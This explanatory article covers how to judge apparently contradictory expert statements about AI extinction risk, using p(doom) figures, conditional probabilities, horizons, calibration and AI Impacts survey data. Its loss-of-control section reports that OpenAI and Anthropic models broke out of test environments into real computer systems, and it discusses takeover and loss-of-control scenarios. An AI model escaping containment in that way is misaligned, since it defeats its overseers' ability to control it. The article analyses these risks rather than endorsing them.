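# Expert Warnings About AI Risk That Contradict Themselves, and How AI Models Should Weigh Them

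## What are these contradictory warnings, and why do they matter to AI models?

Some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill everyone, and some of them also say, in the same interview or the same month, that they expect things to turn out well. Two such statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true when read as being about the same thing, and it can take work to find out whether they are. Language models, AI systems that read and write text, now do part of that work because people ask them what the experts think and how worried to be.

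A very public example of the warning half came on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had spent three years researching how to train models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post on X, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, so he at least had no shares whose value he could raise by promoting AI.

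Colleagues who stayed at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

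The three posts make different claims, though they sound alike and most coverage ran them together. Coxon's date is about 2030, Hubinger's is 2036, and Marks's is vaguer than either. Only Hubinger put a number on the risk. Coxon and Marks were mostly describing what AI developers believe, which someone could check by asking the developers, rather than predicting what will probably happen.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes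 the difference partly to timing, because the American public had already turned against data centres, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning. This matters for a language model that searches the web, because it may find fifty articles that all repeat Coxon's post.

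Hubinger's 10% is far from both ends of the range experts have given. Such a number is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at below 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.999999%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists three estimates in between, with Elon Musk at up to 20%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no.

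### Dr A

Real cases have complications (Anthropic, for one, was about to sell shares to the public), so an invented expert makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In an interview in late 2026, this expert, Dr A, says there is a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2050. A few minutes later, Dr A says, "I am 95% sure we will come through fine."

A reader who sees only Dr A's first remark will put the risk at 20%. One who sees only the second will probably subtract 95 from 100 and get 5%, a quarter of the first figure, even though the same person made both remarks on the same afternoon. A third reader sees both, decides that Dr A is confused or isn't saying anything meaningful, and comes away with no estimate. All three reactions are understandable, and which one a person has depends largely on where an editor or a language model cut the interview.

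The same kind of thing happened to the September posts, which were much simpler than Dr A's interview. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and attaches Coxon's date to it, a claim nobody had made. The article itself attributes the number correctly, but people who read only the headline won't see that. By contrast, the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, leaves the numbers out. Its summary, which is labeled as written by an AI system, reports that Coxon fears systems "that could threaten humanity" and that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed the concern. It includes no probability or date, so its readers can't tell that anyone offered either.

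### What a number like 20% means

A 20% chance of rain has an obvious connection to a record of past days, but there is no such record for human extinction, which has never happened and can happen only once. A 20% chance of extinction is a *degree of belief*. If Dr A really holds it, Dr A thinks extinction by 2050 is exactly as likely as drawing the only black ball, blindfolded, from a bag of five. Degrees of belief still have to obey rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, so anyone who gives extinction 20% gives "no extinction" 80%. The second reader above used this rule to get from 95% to 5%, and also assumed that "come through fine" is the opposite of "AI wipes out humanity".

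Many risk estimates are *conditional probabilities*, which give the probability of one thing if another happens. Suppose Dr A thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, a 50% chance that it wipes out humanity by then if somebody does, and no chance of AI doing so otherwise. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. A journalist could accurately quote Dr A at 50% or at 20%, and the only difference would be the clause "if somebody builds it", which is easily lost in editing. In two sentences quoted by Axios, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if they do lose control most people could die. We can't work out an overall probability from this without numbers for both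 conditions.

Warnings also differ in their *horizon*, the date by which the event has to happen to count. If Dr A's 20% risk by 2050 is spread evenly over the 24 years, it comes to roughly 9% per decade. On that assumption, Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" is a slightly more serious warning, even though the number is half the size. The even spread is crude, since most people who worry about this expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems, but it is good enough to show the problem with Chen's headline. A steady 10% over ten years implies less than 5% by the end of 2030, so the headline roughly doubled the warning by changing the date and keeping the number.

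We can judge a person's probabilities by their *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the person is right. Things called 20% likely should happen about 20% of the time. This is easy to check with weather. In a town where it rains on two days out of ten, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, and one who always says "5%" is poorly calibrated because it rains more often than that.

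The *Brier score* measures forecasting accuracy as a single number. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the days. A lower score is better.

| Daily forecast | Score on a dry day | Score on a wet day | Average over 8 dry and 2 wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |

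Over the ten days, the calibrated forecaster scores better. But on any single dry day the 5% forecaster looks much better, and most days are dry. An observer can learn very little from one outcome about who had the better probability. Human extinction could happen at most once, and if it did, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

A probability also needs a defined event, and published p(doom) figures are vaguest on this point. "Extinction" clearly means that no humans are left, but "doom" usually covers more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the term generally includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, and adds that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Marks's bracket, "or similarly bad outcomes", also allows for outcomes other than extinction. Simon Fraser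 University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* puts dozens of these figures on one chart, and its caption rightly warns readers to compare them with caution because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

"Catastrophe" is broader still, and how much broader depends on the speaker. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a forecasting project in which AI specialists gave a 3% probability to AI wiping out humanity and 12% to AI setting off events that kill at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100. A newspaper might well call either outcome an "AI catastrophe", yet the second probability is four times the first, the same ratio as between Dr A's 20% and the second reader's 5%.

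"Loss of control" is the worst of the three for comparing numbers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed definitions from AI research, policy and other safety-critical industries and found no agreed one. Researchers who met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety used the term for scenarios in which advanced AI operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill by two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts a system that deviates from rules its operators set. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Those episodes were probably losses of control under the bill's definition, but they were not under the Singapore definition, because both companies could still pause the tests.

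Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss-of-control scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain, though still possible. Only "strict" loss of control is both maximally severe and permanent, and it includes human extinction. They acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, but the scale shows that "loss of control" alone doesn't specify how bad the outcome would be. An expert who gives loss of control a 50% chance might be predicting weeks of severe disruption to the world's computer networks, or human extinction.

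### Two jobs for a language model

Suppose now that somebody pastes Dr A's interview into a language model. There are two quite different things they might want.

They might want a *summary*, in which case the model's job is to report what Dr A claimed, and the summary should be judged against the interview. If Dr A gave two numbers that are hard to reconcile, a summary shouldn't replace them with one plausible number in between without saying so. That number may be close to the truth about AI, but Dr A never said it. Similarly, Chen's headline is wrong because it doesn't match the posts, and readers can see that without having an opinion about extinction.

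Or the user might want a *forecast*, in which case the model should estimate how likely the event is, and the estimate is judged by what actually happens. Dr A's interview is then one piece of evidence among many. The model may end up well above 20% or well below 5%, and it can disagree with Dr A without misrepresenting anybody. If it only repeats Dr A's 20%, it hasn't answered the question, because the user asked for the model's own forecast.

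Users rarely say whether they want a forecast or a summary of what someone said. "How likely is it that AI kills us all?" sounds like a request for a forecast, but a model can answer it with a string of quotations. "What did that Anthropic researcher say?" is a request for a summary, but a model's own view of the risk can affect its choice of verb ("admitted", "claimed") or which half of an interview it keeps. Users also don't always know that a model was involved. Lichtenberg's article on the Coxon affair ends with a note that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story and that an editor checked the facts. By the time a remark like Dr A's reaches a reader, it may have passed through a journalist, the journalist's model and the reader's own model, and any of them can drop the "if" or the date.

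## When does a reassurance really contradict a warning?

An "if" or a date that drops out between an interview and its readers can make two compatible remarks look like a contradiction. So before a reader, or a language model, decides that an expert has taken a warning back, it is worth checking that both remarks are about the same thing. Six questions do most of the work, in this order:

1. Did the same person make both statements?
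2. Did they make them on the same occasion, or at least close enough together that a change of mind is unlikely?
3. Are both about the same event?
4. Do both assume the same condition, or none?
5. Do both have the same horizon?
6. Are both about how likely the event is, and not about how good or bad it would be or what the speaker hopes for?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the reassurance and the warning only appear to contradict each other. If every answer is yes, a contradiction is possible but not certain. The questions are ordered for convenience, since the speaker's name and the date are normally on the page, while the event and the condition can be harder to find.

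Many real pairs of warnings and reassurances don't contradict each other. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects experts' estimates. One is from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who in 2023 put his p(doom) above 80% and mentioned that it had been about 20% two years earlier. Someone comparing his remarks from those two years would see a fourfold gap, but he had changed his mind and said so.

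Paul Christiano's two estimates, also from 2023, don't contradict each other because they are for different events. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Either figure could be reported as "Christiano's p(doom)".

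Statements about different events can still contradict each other. If most people dying counts as one way of messing up the future, Christiano's 46% for messing up the future has to be at least as high as his 20% for most people dying, and it is. If the numbers were swapped, he would have contradicted himself, because a 20% chance of the wider event implies at most a 20% chance of most people dying. Horizons work the same way, since extinction by 2036 can't be more likely than extinction by 2050. So when two statements differ in event or horizon, it helps to work out what each implies about the other's event and run the test again on that.

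The last question catches a lot of reassurances. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that AI "will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The benefits half says nothing about how likely the risks are. A drug can cure most patients and kill a few, and a doctor who mentions both isn't wavering. (Many researchers are hopeful and worried at once when surveys ask them, which the next section covers.)

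Recommendations fail this check too. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that regulation should act like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Fortune). Two months later, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among the people who want to slow AI down. These positions may be in tension, but they concern what governments should do, and his estimate of the probability of extinction could be anything.

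### "Probably fine"

Suppose one person says in the same sentence that there is a 10% chance of AI driving humanity extinct by 2050 and that we will probably be fine. These two claims pass all six checks, or nearly do, but they don't contradict each other. A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. "Fine" presumably means more than survival, so we could subtract another 25 points for disasters that leave some people alive. That leaves a 65% chance that we will be fine, and "probably" only requires more than half.

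A warning and "we'll probably be fine" can both be true, even when they feel contradictory. They feel that way because people usually say "we'll probably be fine" to mean "don't worry", and nobody would say it to a fellow passenger about a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A listener can reasonably complain that the tone is off, or that the speaker isn't taking their own number seriously, but those are complaints about the speaker's attitude.

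"Could" is even easier to reconcile with a reassurance. Someone who says that AI could kill us all, and that they don't expect it to, might hold any probability above zero and below 50%. Even at Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%, "could" would be literally true. A person contradicts it only by saying that AI can't kill us all.

Hinton's answer to Kennedy in November follows the same pattern. When Kennedy asked whether there was really a chance of AI exterminating mankind, Hinton replied that there was "a significant chance of that", then that people could still do a lot to prevent it. These statements are compatible, because most dangers worth warning about are preventable, and that's usually why people warn about them. An editor could still make them seem contradictory by cutting the answer into a grim clip and a hopeful one.

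### Dr A's two numbers

Dr A is harder to excuse, because the reassurance came with a number. If "AI wipes out humanity" and "we will come through fine" are an event and its opposite, Dr A's probabilities are incoherent, because they add up to 115% (20% + 95%) instead of 100%.

"Fine" isn't exactly the opposite of extinction, but the difference makes Dr A's contradiction worse. People have to survive to come through fine, and Dr A's warning leaves an 80% chance of survival, so the chance of coming through fine can't be higher than 80%. Anything else that "fine" requires, such as people still being in charge, lowers that chance and takes it further from the 95% in Dr A's reassurance.

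The two statements would conflict less if they covered different periods. If we spread the 20% evenly over the 24 years to 2050, the cumulative risk reaches 5% around the middle of 2032. So if the interviewer had just asked about getting through the present decade, "95% sure" would be about right, or slightly pessimistic.

Or the remarks might have different conditions. Suppose Dr A spent the minutes between them talking about regulation, and meant that the risk is 20% if governments don't regulate AI and 5% if they do. These are two conditional probabilities, and both can be true. The overall risk then depends on how likely regulation is. If Dr A gives it a 60% chance, the sum is

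0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 8% + 3% = 11%.

On this reading, Dr A's two numbers don't conflict, and the overall chance of survival is 89%, which means an 11% risk. Neither number is Dr A's overall estimate, so a reader who uses the 20%, the 5% or their average of 12.5% gets it wrong.

If the interview doesn't support any reading like these, the 115% is a real contradiction. A later section explains how to find the nearest numbers that fit together, but it makes no sense to correct figures that might already be consistent.

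### Hubinger's "low" risk and Axios' "nobody"

Remarks in September by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, were a real and simpler version of the regulation case. He had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM reported that he also stressed that the risk from current models remained low. These claims are compatible because the first covers the next decade and the second covers only current models, but a careless summary could present them as a contradiction.

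But he had named two sources of danger. His concern was superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build their own. The low figure is for models that exist, and the 10% allows for ones that may exist by 2036. An engineer can say, without contradicting herself, that the river is low today and that the dam upstream has a one in ten chance of failing within ten years.

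The same week, Axios printed Samuel Marks's warning that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Further down the same article, the Axios writers said nobody was warning that AI is "an imminent high-level threat". This pair fails on the first question because Marks wrote one statement and Axios wrote the other. He didn't contradict himself, even though a threat a few years away is fairly imminent.

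The reporters probably meant something close to Hubinger's distinction. They went on to explain that AI will soon be able to improve itself and will then become much harder to predict or control. If so, "imminent" was an unfortunate word choice, and the tension comes from the reporters, not the researchers. A language model could easily lose this when summarizing the article. If it wrote "Anthropic researchers say AI could cause human extinction within a few years but is not an imminent threat", it would attribute to the researchers a contradiction that none of them had written.

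Coxon had said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In reply, Anthropic told City AM that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. These claims come from different speakers, so nobody has contradicted themselves. The claims may also be compatible, because the strongest safeguards in an industry can still be too weak.

### Geoffrey Hinton's numbers

Hinton is the hardest real case. He has been giving odds in public since 2023, and reporters have attached them to several different events.

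| Date | Figure | Event, as quoted or reported | Horizon, as quoted or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | between 0 and 100%; "not inconceivable" | AI wiping out humanity | none |
| 2024 | more than 50% as his own view; 10–20% allowing for other people's | "the existential threat" | none |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | extinction, or "catastrophic consequences" | 30 years |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI taking over | none |
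| 9 September 2026 | about 10% | AI killing all humans | ten years, perhaps less |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% | "destroy us" | none |

The joke about 0 and 100% came in an interview with CBS. News articles quoted "not inconceivable" and mostly left out the rest, as a forum post called *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* complained at the time. The rest included the condition "if we're sensible".

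Hinton's figures from 2024 look the most contradictory, because he gave two different estimates of the same threat in the same minute. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He then explained that he doesn't usually say this, because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10–20% was a plausible figure once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. He added that we have a good chance of surviving.

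What reconciles them is that only the higher figure is purely his. It is where his own reasoning leads, and the lower one is where he ends up after giving weight to people who disagree with him. We can check that this is at least arithmetically sensible. Say his own figure is 55% and the other people average 5% (both numbers are made up). To land on 15%, in the middle of his range, he would give his own view a fifth of the weight:

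0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 11% + 4% = 15%.

That is modest for somebody who helped invent the technology, but it isn't confused. In ordinary English, a 45% chance of surviving something is a pretty good chance, so "good chance of surviving" fits either figure.

A less flattering reading is that Hinton believes the 50% figure and that 10–20% is what he thinks he can say in public. His explanation gives some support to both readings. Either way, he gave both numbers and explained how they were related, but people who quote him have tended to keep only one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives only the "more than 50 percent", which it correctly labels as his personal estimate. Most news reports give only the 10–20%. Their readers would therefore disagree with the paper's readers by a factor of about three on what Hinton thinks.

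Hinton's 10–20% already takes other experts' opinions into account, so a model that averages it with those experts' own figures to make a forecast counts their opinions twice. His figure above 50% is more useful for averaging, even though he doesn't fully endorse it.

After 2024, Geoffrey Hinton's number stays fairly steady, but the event it refers to changes. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* (2024) covered his interview with BBC Radio 4. In one paragraph of the article he warns about extinction within three decades, and in the next he gives a 10–20% chance of "catastrophic consequences for humanity". In a 2025 interview that Fortune quoted, he gave 10–20% as the chance "that these things will take over". Takeover and extinction are different events. If takeover has a 15% chance, and half of all takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of extinction by that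 route is 7.5%.

Reports of a single quarrel in autumn 2026 disagree about which event Hinton's estimate refers to. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as a 10–20% chance that AI causes "societal collapse". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. These are different outcomes, since societies have collapsed before without humanity going extinct. Anyone comparing Hinton's estimate with someone else's should check the recording or transcript to see what he was asked.

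On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays Business Insider's account of the interview, so his remarks here have been translated into Chinese and back. Hinton said that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody really knows how to make a good one, and that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%. He also said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The article wrongly attributes Hubinger's "more than 10%" to Coxon, as Chen's headline does.

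The time horizons suggest that Hinton had become more worried since the Radio 4 interview, even though 10% is the bottom of his old range. A steady 15% risk over thirty years is only about 5% per decade, so if his 10% applies to the ten years, he had roughly doubled the rate.

A sceptic might also ask how Hinton can know that 1% is silly if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The best answer is probably that a 1% estimate means being 99% sure that humanity will survive, and nobody has the evidence to be that sure about something so new. That's a decent argument against going as low as 1%, but it doesn't justify 10%, which still means being 90% sure of survival.

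Six weeks after *Newsnight*, the El País headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted Hinton as thinking "there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". So in October he apparently gave the same figure he had called silly in September.

This is the pair among Hinton's statements that comes closest to a contradiction. The speaker is the same, the events are near enough the same, neither statement has a condition attached, and both are about likelihood. The headline has no horizon, which only makes the clash worse, because the risk over all future time can't be lower than the risk over ten years. That leaves the date. Six weeks is long enough to change one's mind, but just eight days before the headline the Guardian had published an interview in which Hinton was still defending his 10–20%, and in November he was telling Kennedy that the chance was "significant". (Some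 people would call a 1% chance of extermination significant, so the November remark is weaker evidence.)

It seems more likely that a clause was left out somewhere than that Hinton cut his estimate tenfold in a week, but this is a guess about what he said. Until someone checks it against his full answer, a model that cites the 1% estimate should also cite the 10% estimate and give both dates.

### Huang's objection

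The Guardian interview was partly a reply to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On his podcast in September, Ezra Klein had asked Huang about Hinton's 10% estimate. Scribner reports that Huang said it was "not grounded on science" or on research, and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful and argued that they could scare young people out of going to college. Constantin also quotes Huang as saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

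The charge of being wrong doesn't apply to this estimate, because a 10–20% chance of something happening in the coming decades can't have been proved wrong by 2026. If we are all still here in 2050, that will be only weak evidence against it. Hinton defended his record by pointing to rogue AI agents that communicate among themselves. He told the Guardian that this idea was widely dismissed as science fiction not long ago, "and it's all happened".

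Huang's point about the lack of research is stronger, and Hinton had already conceded most of it. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability, and he had used the same phrase in the 2025 interview. The two largely agree about the evidence. They disagree about what to do with a number that has so little evidence behind it, and Huang thinks people should stop giving it.

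Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If somebody told you that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". It hardly matters that the 10% is a guess, because you wouldn't get on at 5% or 1% either. But the comparison assumes that the odds you're told are credible, which is what Huang disputes. It also assumes that you lose little by staying off. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but Huang thinks that AI will create jobs and benefit society broadly, and that the alarm itself does harm.

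The fairest reading of Hinton's 10% is that he means it as a rough probability and wouldn't defend the exact figure. If he used the number only to sound serious, it would fail the last of the six questions, and no reassurance could contradict it. That reading would clear him of contradiction too easily, and his bus comparison makes sense only if the 10% is a probability. "Wild guess" is therefore part of his claim rather than a retraction, and a summary that gives the number without it makes Hinton sound surer than he is.

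### What a single p(doom) leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares collect p(doom) figures but don't much like them. In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they argue that a single probability is "defeatist" because it hides a guess about how society will respond. They would prefer several probabilities, each conditional on a different response. They see "a world of difference" between somebody who thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe and somebody who thinks it can but won't.

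A small example shows how much a single figure can hide. Two experts both say 50%. One thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 50% whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 90% if companies carry on as they are and 10% if governments stop them in time, with even odds on governments doing so:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

The second expert thinks government action would lower the risk by 80 percentage points, while the first thinks it would make no difference. A minister who hears only "50%" from both wouldn't know that they disagree about whether government action, the only thing a minister can change, would help.

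Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy. If most people with a high p(doom) think the world could prevent a catastrophe but won't, and everyone else assumes they mean it can't, people may give up on preventing a disaster they could have stopped. This is possible but speculative, and alarming numbers can also get people to act, which is presumably one reason for publishing a page of them. The two also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards and forget what they stand for. They think even a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify shutting down the whole field.

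The objection seems right as advice to somebody summarising an expert. If the expert gave separate figures for separate responses, the summary should keep them separate, because Dr A's 20% and 5% are more informative than the combined figure of 11%. The objection is less convincing as advice to forecasters. Someone who asks for the overall probability of a catastrophe wants the world's response taken into account, so somebody has to estimate how likely each response is. A forecaster can give the overall figure without hiding the conditional ones by reporting them together.

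### Too much charity

Philosophers use the phrase *principle of charity* for the habit of interpreting what people say in a way that makes it reasonable. It is a good habit, but it can hide real contradictions, because we can reconcile anything if we assume enough unstated conditions. Given any two figures for the same risk, we can invent a condition and say that one figure applies if the condition holds and the other if it doesn't. The result always obeys the rules of probability, and by choosing how likely the condition is, we can put the overall risk anywhere between the two figures.

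An expert might say "I'm 99% sure AI will kill us all" and then "I'm 99% sure we'll be fine". We could make these statements consistent by adding "if anyone builds superintelligence" to the first and "if nobody does" to the second. For some people this would be the correct reading. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, put the "if" in the title of their book. But if we reconciled every such pair by adding conditions, we couldn't distinguish a careful expert from one who says whatever suits the moment.

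So a reading needs support in the speaker's own words. Hubinger himself separated current models from superintelligence, and Hinton explained in the same answer how he got from one of his 2024 figures to the other. Hinton also qualified the most hopeful thing he said in September. In an interview with the Atlantic that Ma quotes, he said that if a more intelligent AI had our well-being as its main concern, "then maybe we're safer", and immediately added that this is not AI systems' main concern at present.

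A condition in the interviewer's question is nearly as good as one the expert states, provided the expert answered the question as asked. Something the expert said elsewhere in the same month is weaker evidence, but still useful. We can't infer that the expert meant a condition just because it would make them sound sensible. The missing clause in the El País headline has no supporting evidence of these kinds yet, so it is only a guess.

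The regulation reading of Dr A's two numbers assumes both that they depend on whether regulation happens and that regulation is 60% likely. If the transcript contains both points, Dr A's overall estimate is 11%. If Dr A mentioned regulation but never said how likely it was, the overall estimate could be anything from 5% to 20%, and anyone who writes 11% has made up part of it. If the few minutes between the two remarks were about something else entirely, the two numbers can't both be right, and a summary should present them as contradictory.

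## How consistent are experts' risk estimates in surveys?

Survey questions are fixed and specify the event and any conditions, so surveys can show how consistent experts' risk estimates are without the influence of an interviewer or editor. The estimates are more consistent than newspaper quotations would suggest, but small changes in wording can still produce answers that don't make sense together.

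### Hopeful researchers who still see a risk

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third survey, from October 2023. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered $50 for taking part, and received responses from 2,778 people, or 15%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but people betting on the result in a prediction market that DismalScientist (2024) set up were still waiting for it in March 2026.

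Almost all the researchers were asked to assume that somebody eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of these researchers, 68% gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones, but 48% of those optimists also gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome.

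A researcher can consistently expect a good outcome and still give an extremely bad one a 5% chance. For example, an optimist might answer 25% extremely good, 35% good, 20% neutral, 15% bad and 5% extremely bad. These add up to 100%, and good outcomes are three times as likely as bad ones. This is the same position as "a 10% risk, but we'll probably be fine", and it is common. Multiplying the two percentages shows that about a third of all the researchers leaned towards a good outcome and gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

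Dr A couldn't have given 20% and 95% on this form, because the five numbers had to add up to 100%. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the researchers would have been coherent without that rule.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

By 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had decided that "extremely bad" was too vague, and she added two questions about extinction. She asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and for the probability that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI systems.

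The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. But as Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported, the median answer was 5% for AI of any kind and 10% for failure to control it. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order.)

These two numbers would be incoherent if Dr A gave both in an interview. No researcher in the survey gave both, because each saw only one of the questions. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, which is a good way to measure the effect of wording, since two large random groups should hold much the same opinions on average. But it can only reveal an inconsistency between the groups. All 311 people who answered in 2022 could have had coherent views if the more worried ones happened to get the second question.

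Grace suggested this explanation herself, and added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so few answer 7%. If slightly fewer than half of a group say 10% or more, the median may well be 5%, and a few more answers of 10% would move it to 10%.

The 2023 survey had many more respondents and added a third wording of the question. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more to each wording.

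| Event in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

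The first two rows show the rounding problem clearly. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that took it past half, so the median doubled. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, was about a fifth higher. "Researchers think loss of control is twice as likely as extinction from AI of any kind" would be an absurd summary and would exaggerate the discrepancy.

Rounding doesn't explain why the mean is higher, so we can use the spread of the answers to check whether luck does. In 2022, the means differed by 4.8 percentage points, and with such small groups, luck alone would produce a gap that big about one time in twelve. In 2023, the gap was 3.2 points, but the groups were so much larger that luck would produce it less than 1% of the time. Grace was therefore right to be cautious about the 2022 data, but the wording probably did affect the 2023 answers. At least some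 researchers would presumably have given incoherent answers if they had seen each question separately. We can't tell which ones, and many might have corrected themselves on seeing the two together.

The third row is also consistent by the same test, because extinction within 100 years is included in extinction at any time and has a lower mean estimate.

The last row is harder to explain. The same people answered this question and one of the other three, so chance differences between groups can't explain the gap. Human extinction is the question's example of an extremely bad outcome, and assuming that very powerful machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk. Yet the mean is only 9%, compared with 14% to 19% in the other rows. Either some individuals gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one, or they think humanity could be permanently disempowered without that being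 extremely bad. Some people do hold the second view, so the gap doesn't prove incoherence. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but overstates the consistency of the means.

Some individuals also gave incoherent answers. When asked when AI would reach various milestones, 196 people, or 7% of participants, gave probabilities that fell over time, which is like giving something a 30% chance of happening within ten years and a 20% chance of happening within twenty. The team treated these answers as mistakes and removed them. Some were probably typing errors, but even people who work with probabilities professionally can get them wrong on a form.

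The largest wording effect was in forecasts about automation, not extinction. Researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The form of the answer also mattered. People who gave a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

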